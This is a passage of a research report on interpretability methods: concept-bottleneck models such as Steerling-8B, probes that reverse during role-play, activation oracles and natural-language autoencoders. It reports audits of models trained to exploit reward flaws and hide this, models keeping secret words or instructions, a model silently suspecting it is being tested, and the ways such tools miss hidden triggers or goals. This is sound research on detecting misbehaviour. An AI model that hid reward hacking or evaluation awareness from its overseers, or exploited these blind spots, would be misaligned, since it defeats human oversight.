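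Rounding each concept to yes or no before the last step would remove the leak in the sorting example, because 0.6 and 0.9 would both become 1. Almudévar and colleagues propose a less strict remedy: a training penalty that makes each unit's value predictable from its concept label alone. Either way, the network could no longer distinguish foreign from domestic parcels unless someone added a concept for destination. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting the last step to the bottleneck can make a model substantially worse at its task. Some designs therefore add a bypass that lets other information affect the answer without passing through the concepts.

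### Steerling-8B

The most ambitious concept model for language is Steerling-8B, from Guide Labs. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes it as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. It has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 and doesn't have to write strictly from left to right.

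Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how the company built it. An automatic system first labelled the training text, passage by passage, with 33,732 concepts. A concept module between the last transformer layer and the final matrix then splits the activation *h* into three parts:

*h* = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual.

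The known part is a weighted sum of learned vectors, one for each labelled concept. The discovered part is a similar sum over 101,196 further concepts that have no labels during training. The residual is whatever the other two parts do not reconstruct. Since the final matrix takes weighted sums, the score of every possible next token splits exactly into contributions from individual concepts and from the residual.

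About three quarters of the concepts therefore have no meaning fixed in advance. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) explains that the company names them once training is finished, by looking at the tokens each one promotes most, much as researchers label SAE latents. On the company's own measure of coherence, discovered concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30 and known ones between 0.35 and 0.45.

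The residual also makes the bottleneck much looser than the name suggests. It restores everything the concepts miss, so the module's output is identical to its input, and removing the module in ordinary use would not change the model's predictions. The bottleneck restricts the model during training, when the method sometimes drops parts of the residual and sometimes replaces the model's concept predictions with the correct labels. Every transformer layer before the module can compute in any format.

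Madsen and colleagues call a variable native if it is part of the computation that produces the output, so they count the concepts as native. This report's definition is stricter because it requires a later operation to read the variable. The final matrix reads only the total, so the split into concepts needs further evidence, as did the split into subcomponents in parameter decomposition.

Their main evidence is that the concepts account for 87.6 percent of the model's scores. This figure combines known and discovered concepts, so it does not measure how much comes through the known ones alone. It also adds up the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs. If the known concepts contribute 10 to a token's score, the discovered ones −9 and the residual 1, the concepts account for 95 percent by this measure, although the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

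Madsen and colleagues kept the residual because a real bottleneck made a smaller model, of about 1.5 billion parameters, perform worse. Without the residual, the smaller model's loss was clearly higher throughout training, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense where guessing would give 25 percent, fell from about 36 to 31 percent.

Another experiment shows that training pushes the model towards leakage. During training, the method replaces some of the model's concept predictions with the correct labels, partly to stop the language objective from adding other information to them. The researchers had a language model rate how well each concept's top tokens matched its name. When they phased out the replacement early, performance did not change, but the rating settled near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when they kept replacing half of the predictions.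 In the full model, they phased it out only in a late stage of training, and the rating stayed at 3.77.

### Does steering the concepts work?

If the model computes with a concept, adding the concept's vector to the residual stream should switch the concept on. After the main training run, this often failed for less common concepts, roughly a third of which never became active at any strength. A concept's writing vector and the small network that reads its value are separate parts of the model, and they evidently did not match. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the lack of steering during training, so they trained the model further with steering included. Average scores for expressing the requested concept then rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and text quality scores rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Naming the concept in the prompt, tested before this extra training, scored 0.91 and 1.59, which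 is slightly better overall than the improved steering.

*Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024, updated 2026), an essay by the company's chief executive, makes much stronger claims for steering. Adebayo writes that suppressing the concepts responsible for harmful outputs reduces those outputs from 80 to 29 percent, a larger reduction than fine-tuning on 10,000 labelled examples produces.

An outside test gave far less encouraging results. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked Steerling-8B to recognise medical emergencies in short case descriptions. They chose the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between emergencies the model had caught and ones it had missed. They then set these concepts to various levels and compared the results with those from making the same changes to random concepts.

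| Change | Missed emergencies corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected concepts switched off | 17 | 25 |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 | 29 |

Statistically, the selected concepts did no better than random ones. The best setting switched the selected concepts off, which is odd because a concept that signals danger should help when it is on. The concepts come from a general library, so they may not have covered these emergencies well. Basu and colleagues also scored the free-text answers by keywords, which is crude. Methods that work on ordinary models had trouble too. In Qwen 2.5 7B, steering with an SAE changed no answers, and the best method corrected 24 percent of the misses while losing 6 percent of the correct detections. Still, the test does not support the idea that labelled concepts make a model's errors easy to fix.

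### What the concept module costs

On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B averages 51.6 percent. Six open models of similar size average about 58, ranging from 48.2 for Llama 2 7B to 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B, and all used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling-8B's result is respectable, but the models also differ in data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much the concepts lower the score.

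Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the module, and they conclude that it reduces performance by the same small amount at every scale. The comparison is hard to interpret because the list of concepts stays the same size as the models grow, so the module's share of the parameters falls from about 89 percent in the smallest models to about 4 percent at 8 billion parameters. As the researchers acknowledge, this puts the smallest concept models at a disadvantage and makes their improvement with scale look steeper than it is. The models in this comparison also kept the residual, so the result does not show that a strict bottleneck would reduce performance as little.

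### Whether to train for interpretability

Some researchers think this approach is misguided. They argue that a successful network has to reflect the structure of the world, and that choosing an architecture amounts to guessing that structure. Decision trees, for example, are easy to read, but the random forests built from them were about as hard to interpret as neural networks, and weaker than today's networks. Training works around a mild restriction and leaves the network nearly as messy as before, while a severe restriction stops the network from learning what it needs. Researchers also learn little from a failure about what to change, because they see only another messy network. These critics think people should first study how trained networks and the world are organised, and build in only what they have found.

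One of the developers of the weight-sparse models replied that progress does not require guessing nearly everything correctly in advance. Sparse activation is a crude assumption, yet the SAE latents it produced seem closer to the right units than neurons do. Requiring sparse connections as well allowed simple descriptions of some behaviour that had previously taken many interconnected SAE latents to describe. The developer would keep adding restrictions and see whether the models become easier to understand.

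The two sides also disagree about how much less efficient these networks would be. The same developer considers the factor of 100 to 1,000 pessimistic because the team had concentrated on getting the method to work at all. The developer also argues that a fully understood model would be very valuable for research even if it were 100 times less efficient than the best models, or about one GPT generation behind. Others add that computers and optimisation methods have improved so much that some abandoned architectures might now work well enough to learn from.

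The quotation-mark circuit counts against the strongest form of the pessimistic argument, because a crude restriction produced variables that the network has been shown to use. Steerling-8B fits the pessimists' view better. Its concept module assumes that every feature is a direction with a single value, and the model performed well only when the residual could carry whatever did not fit this format. For example, a network that needs the position of a month on a circle would have to divide that position among several concepts or leave it in the residual.

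The developer of a small language model for DNA informally reported mixed results. An activation function designed for interpretability produced many neurons with clear meanings. But the developer had hoped to find one neuron for each of two known 22-letter motifs, and the model instead had groups of neurons that each responded to a single position. Another restriction was based on the established fact that DNA's two strands carry the same sequence in complementary form. Models with this symmetry built in trained far faster than models without it, so this restriction improved performance. However, the unrestricted models learned some features that responded the same way to either strand, which the restricted models never appeared to learn.

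## What can be read directly once the format is known

Whether researchers discover a network's format or build it in, their tests classify each candidate feature as native, a proxy or undecided. The feature's usefulness then depends on the goal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes pragmatic interpretability, which works towards practical safety tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims for complete mechanistic understanding. A proxy is often good enough for pragmatic work, but it cannot provide complete understanding.

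### Five uses for a feature

A proxy is enough for an alarm that flags texts on a certain topic, as long as the texts resemble the test data. The operator can measure how often the alarm is right on fresh examples and expect about the same rate on further texts from the same source. Learning that the feature is native would not change that rate, so a feature whose status is undecided is also enough.

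A proxy can't be relied on to predict what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs, because its correlation may fail there. A native feature is more reliable because the weights don't change between inputs, so later layers will read it in the same way. But its label may no longer fit. Suppose that the "going abroad" variable in the post-sorting network rises for any address in a foreign language. It will rise for a domestic letter with an address in Polish, and the network will send that letter abroad. The variable still predicts what the network does, even though the label "going abroad" is false for this letter.

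Steering requires a vector that changes the output in the intended way. A proxy vector sometimes does this, because adding it also changes the variable that later layers use. Using a proxy is justified only if its effect has been measured, and only on inputs similar to those tested. A native feature is a better starting point, but the vector used to read a variable may not be the right one to add, and a curved feature requires a different vector at each point.

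A proxy is not enough for editing weights, because a change to them can affect how the model responds to every input. The editor has to know which weights read or write the variable and what else those weights do. The emoticon edit was a favourable case because the edited piece handled little besides emoticons.

The hardest claim to establish is that a model lacks some thought or goal. A feature that stays at zero cannot show this, even if the feature is native, because the model might store the same content at another layer, in another format, or without using a variable at all. For example, the usual probes failed to detect sequences that small recurrent networks stored by scale.

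| Purpose | Proxy | Undecided | Native |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging inputs like those tested | Enough, with a measured error rate | Enough, with a measured error rate | Enough, with a measured error rate |
| Predicting behaviour on new inputs | Not enough | A guess to test | A good basis, if the label still fits and other influences are known |
| Steering | Only where tests have shown the effect | Only where tests have shown the effect | A good starting point, but the effect still needs testing |
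| Editing weights | Not enough | Not enough | Enough after checking what else uses the weights |
| Claiming that a thought or goal is absent | Not enough | Not enough | Not enough without a complete account of the model |

### A reading that reversed during a conversation

The category "inputs like those tested" is narrow enough that a single conversation can take a model out of it. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and gave Gemma 3 27B each question with both possible answers. They trained a linear probe on the activation at the word "yes" or "no" to tell factual answers from non-factual ones.

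After the user declared an "opposite day" and the conversation included two reversed answers, the first version of the probe ranked false answers to new questions above true ones. It might have learned which answer fit the conversation instead of which was true. The researchers therefore added opposite-day conversations to the training data and labeled the answers in them by whether they were actually true.

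They then replayed two ready-made conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The improved probe still separated true from false answers to general questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic it ranked the false answers above the true ones. The model's own answers also changed, and the table gives the percentage it got right.

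| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

The Othello colour probe also reversed, but for the whole board whenever the turn changed. Here the general questions kept their order, so a single switch that reverses everything cannot explain the result. Lampinen and colleagues think that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. When the model voiced both sides of an argument about its consciousness, the reading shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories had much less effect than conversations. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4-billion-parameter version.

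The direction could still be native. If later layers read something like "true according to the current speaker", that variable would match the facts in ordinary use but not in role play. The format would then be the same in role play, but the label "factual" would no longer fit. The probe would fail as a lie detector whether or not the direction is native, and the experiment cannot show which is the case because it measures activations after the answer is already in the text.

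A separate steering test used a direction taken from just before the answer. With no prior conversation, pushing the model's activations along this direction made it answer "yes" more often to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it answer "no" more often. In the consciousness conversation, the push had its usual effect, so a direction that works in one long conversation may not work in another. The study covers only a few conversations, and nobody knows how common such reversals are.

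### Turning activations into sentences

A researcher uses a probe to answer one question chosen in advance. Newer methods use a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences. This would be the most direct way to read activations if the descriptions were reliable.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles by fine-tuning copies of the target model. Each question contains placeholder tokens, one for every activation. If *v* is the target's activation and *h* is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, they replace *h* after an early layer with

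*h* + |*h*| *v*/|*v*|,

which adds the target's activation at the same length as the oracle's. The training data had about a million examples. Some asked about instructions that the target had received, some asked yes-or-no questions about a text, and some asked for the words just before or after the activations.

In one test, the researchers applied the oracles to models that had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, the target model followed an encoded instruction that it would not reveal. The oracle scored 59 percent and the best such earlier method scored 52 percent. The oracles' training data included no activations from these altered models.

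A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in text without being asked a question about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the target model. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word in its input and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both are first trained on text summaries written by another model, which teaches them to use readable English. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that bring the reconstruction closer to the original. The few paragraphs of description take the place of the few active latents in an SAE. For three Claude models, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance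 in the activations.

If a description is right, editing it should have a predictable effect. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted related words. They ran both descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the method worked only about half the time.

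This is evidence that the activation contained a plan that later steps use, because the test measures the model's output and not just the quality of the reconstruction. The evidence is not conclusive, because replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the behaviour of Opus 4.6. The replacement did work on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

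### The network's variable or the translator's guess

A verbaliser can answer correctly from its own knowledge of the world rather than from the activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an unmodified copy of the model, and LIT fine-tunes the copy first. On questions such as which currency a country uses, LIT was right 64 percent of the time and Patchscopes 38 percent. A Llama model that saw only the original text also scored 64 percent, so high scores on such questions do not show that a verbaliser reports anything that could not be inferred from the text.

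Li and colleagues then taught a target model facts about invented people with invented attributes. Neither verbaliser recovered any of these facts. In the reverse test, only the verbaliser had been taught the facts, so a faithful translation of the target would not have included them. LIT still gave the taught answer to between 12 and 45 percent of the questions, depending on the attribute. Guessing may explain part of this, because each attribute had at most ten possible values.

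Activation oracles did better with more varied training. They recovered biographical facts and secret words that researchers had taught only to the target model, so an oracle can sometimes report information it was not trained on. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text, which makes its successes hard to evaluate.

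The main problem with NLAs is invented detail. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Using only the descriptions, another language model could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time. Yet the source text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93 percent of the descriptions' claims. In one text, Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly identified that the text was giving a person's real name, but it contained the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

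A claim that the text does not support can still be true of the activation, which may encode a plan for the next line that appears nowhere in the text. This does not excuse invented names. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their own NLAs.

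Good reconstruction requires only that a description identify the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a state described both as responding to words like "sorry" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim, in which case the second could be false or missing without affecting the score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately instead of treating good reconstruction as a test of the whole description.

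A true and informative claim can also earn no reward. Suppose an activation of length one is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the possible activations average to zero with or without it. Any guess of length one therefore has an expected squared error of 2 in both cases, and the verbaliser gets no extra reward for giving the description. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" helps by ruling out up. In three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

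Another remedy is to reward true claims directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had a language model check claims against the text during a short final phase of training, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate. When the checking ran throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges.

The theme of an NLA's description therefore often comes from the network, while the details are often guesses added in translation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were true more often than specific claims, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking the conclusions by other methods. In its public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic wrote less cautiously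 that activations "encode Claude's thoughts".

### What the sentences are good for

Descriptions can reveal information missing from a model's answers. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B texts and asked it for the author's age group, the author's native language or the period of writing. With almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its activations than when given the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so the result reflects Qwen's ability to answer as well as the NLA.

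NLAs have also helped with audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an auditing agent a model that was trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this. With an NLA, the agent could find the root cause without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The team also used NLAs to look for cases where Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but did not say so. The NLA descriptions mentioned such a suspicion in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated one.

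The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. This could happen because the model believed it was being tested, but as Šekrst and Geld point out, it could also happen if the model's state tracked only how artificial a prompt looks. The probes for evaluation awareness that had learned to detect benchmark layouts had the same weakness.

Results are worse for predicting behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours and tested which prompt changes removed them. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the parameters to a and b. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict, from the original transcript, whether a proposed change would alter the behaviour. Access to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE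 did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but NLA descriptions explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the changes that mattered.

This result bears on the general activation language models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic hope to develop. These could describe what a model represents, which earlier words shaped that representation, and how an intervention would change the model's behaviour, without anyone running the experiment. The researchers name reliability, legibility and cost as the main practical difficulties. Better descriptions of what an activation contains would not be enough to predict the effect of an intervention, because that also requires knowing what later layers do with those contents.

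### The hope for one internal format

A general translator would be easier to build if each network used a consistent format throughout. One argument for expecting this is that different parts of a network need to work together, like a customer ordering sculptures and the artist who makes them. The customer and artist can agree on a number for each possible sculpture if there are only a few, but if there are very many, it is easier to specify details such as the number of figures and the expression on each face. Either way, each message must mean the same thing every time, or the artist will make the wrong sculpture. Parts of a network that exchange information should likewise develop a stable format.

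On this view, understanding a network is like reading programs in an unknown programming language. Learning the language is hard, but afterwards every program is much easier to read. There can still be exceptions, because different parts of the network might each have their own way of reading its model of the world, and these parts need not share an internal structure.

Some findings suggest that a format learned in one part of a model can help read other parts. The residual stream is a shared channel, and Llama's addition step uses the same base-10 sums for months, weekdays, hours and plain arithmetic. Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA only on activations from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. On six models with secret words, it recovered the word more reliably from earlier layers than from layer 24, so those layers must share some of layer 24's format. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs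 also transfer well between fine-tuned versions of the same model, though they did not study this carefully.

The format does not seem to carry over easily between model families. When Li and colleagues trained a Llama verbaliser on Llama activations, its accuracy on six kinds of question ranged from 41 to 84 percent. A Ministral verbaliser trained on the same model's activations scored between 0 and 20 percent. Even within one model, different circuits could read the same activation in different ways, as in the example with animals and attributes, so a consistent format need not mean a single list of features. The conversation study also shows that a researcher can attach the wrong meaning to a stable direction.

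### Dispositions that no variable records

The strong feature hypothesis goes beyond a consistent format by combining the strong linear representation hypothesis with the claim that each direction stands for one concept a person could understand. If this is true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe the whole computation, and researchers could check a model's safety by searching the catalogue for anything dangerous.

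A sparse autoencoder researcher has argued against this hypothesis. Some variables, like a counter of how many times a program has repeated a step, may have no meaning outside the computation. Such a variable would be hard to label from only the texts that activate it. Its meaning depends on how the network uses it, which may differ between circuits.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the more fundamental objection when he distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones. A chess player may have a mental picture of the board, but something must then choose a move from that picture. If applying each rule required another stored rule, the chain would never end, so at some point the system must simply behave in a certain way. AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations, may prefer a move because of the outcome of a very long search, and there may be no variable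 that represents the reason.

The post-sorting network could have a disposition of this kind. Suppose one neuron sends handwritten items for manual checking, another sends items without a postcode, and a third sends items with unusual stamps. The network will then delay letters from private individuals more often than business mail. A complete list of its variables would include the three cues and the decision to check an item, but not "private sender". Someone looking for a variable that represented the bias would find none, although the bias would be obvious from the network's behaviour.

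Goals might work the same way. A bacterium behaves as though trying to maximise its descendants, but it has no internal representation of that goal. If a language model pursued a goal through many separate habits, a search for a "goal" feature could find nothing.

There is some evidence for tacit rules in trained networks. In the Othello model, the rule for legal moves seems to be spread over many neurons that each handle a particular line of discs. Bazzani and Mossing also found that neither longer training nor their improvements to NLAs made the descriptions better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. That would make sense if the weights store such dispositions, but NLAs may just be bad at reporting them.

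Searching for explicit features is still useful, because networks do store and use some variables explicitly, as the Othello board and the quotation-mark circuit show. One such finding is enough to show that a model represents something. To guarantee that something is absent, researchers would have to rule out both tacit dispositions and content that the reader misses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to state the trigger even when other methods can detect it. In their audit of the model with the hidden objective, descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned the reward system. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the NLA's descriptions revealed the model's suspicion that it was being tested less often than the model stated it openly. This was partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from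 each long response, but the descriptions also missed the suspicion at tokens right next to those statements.
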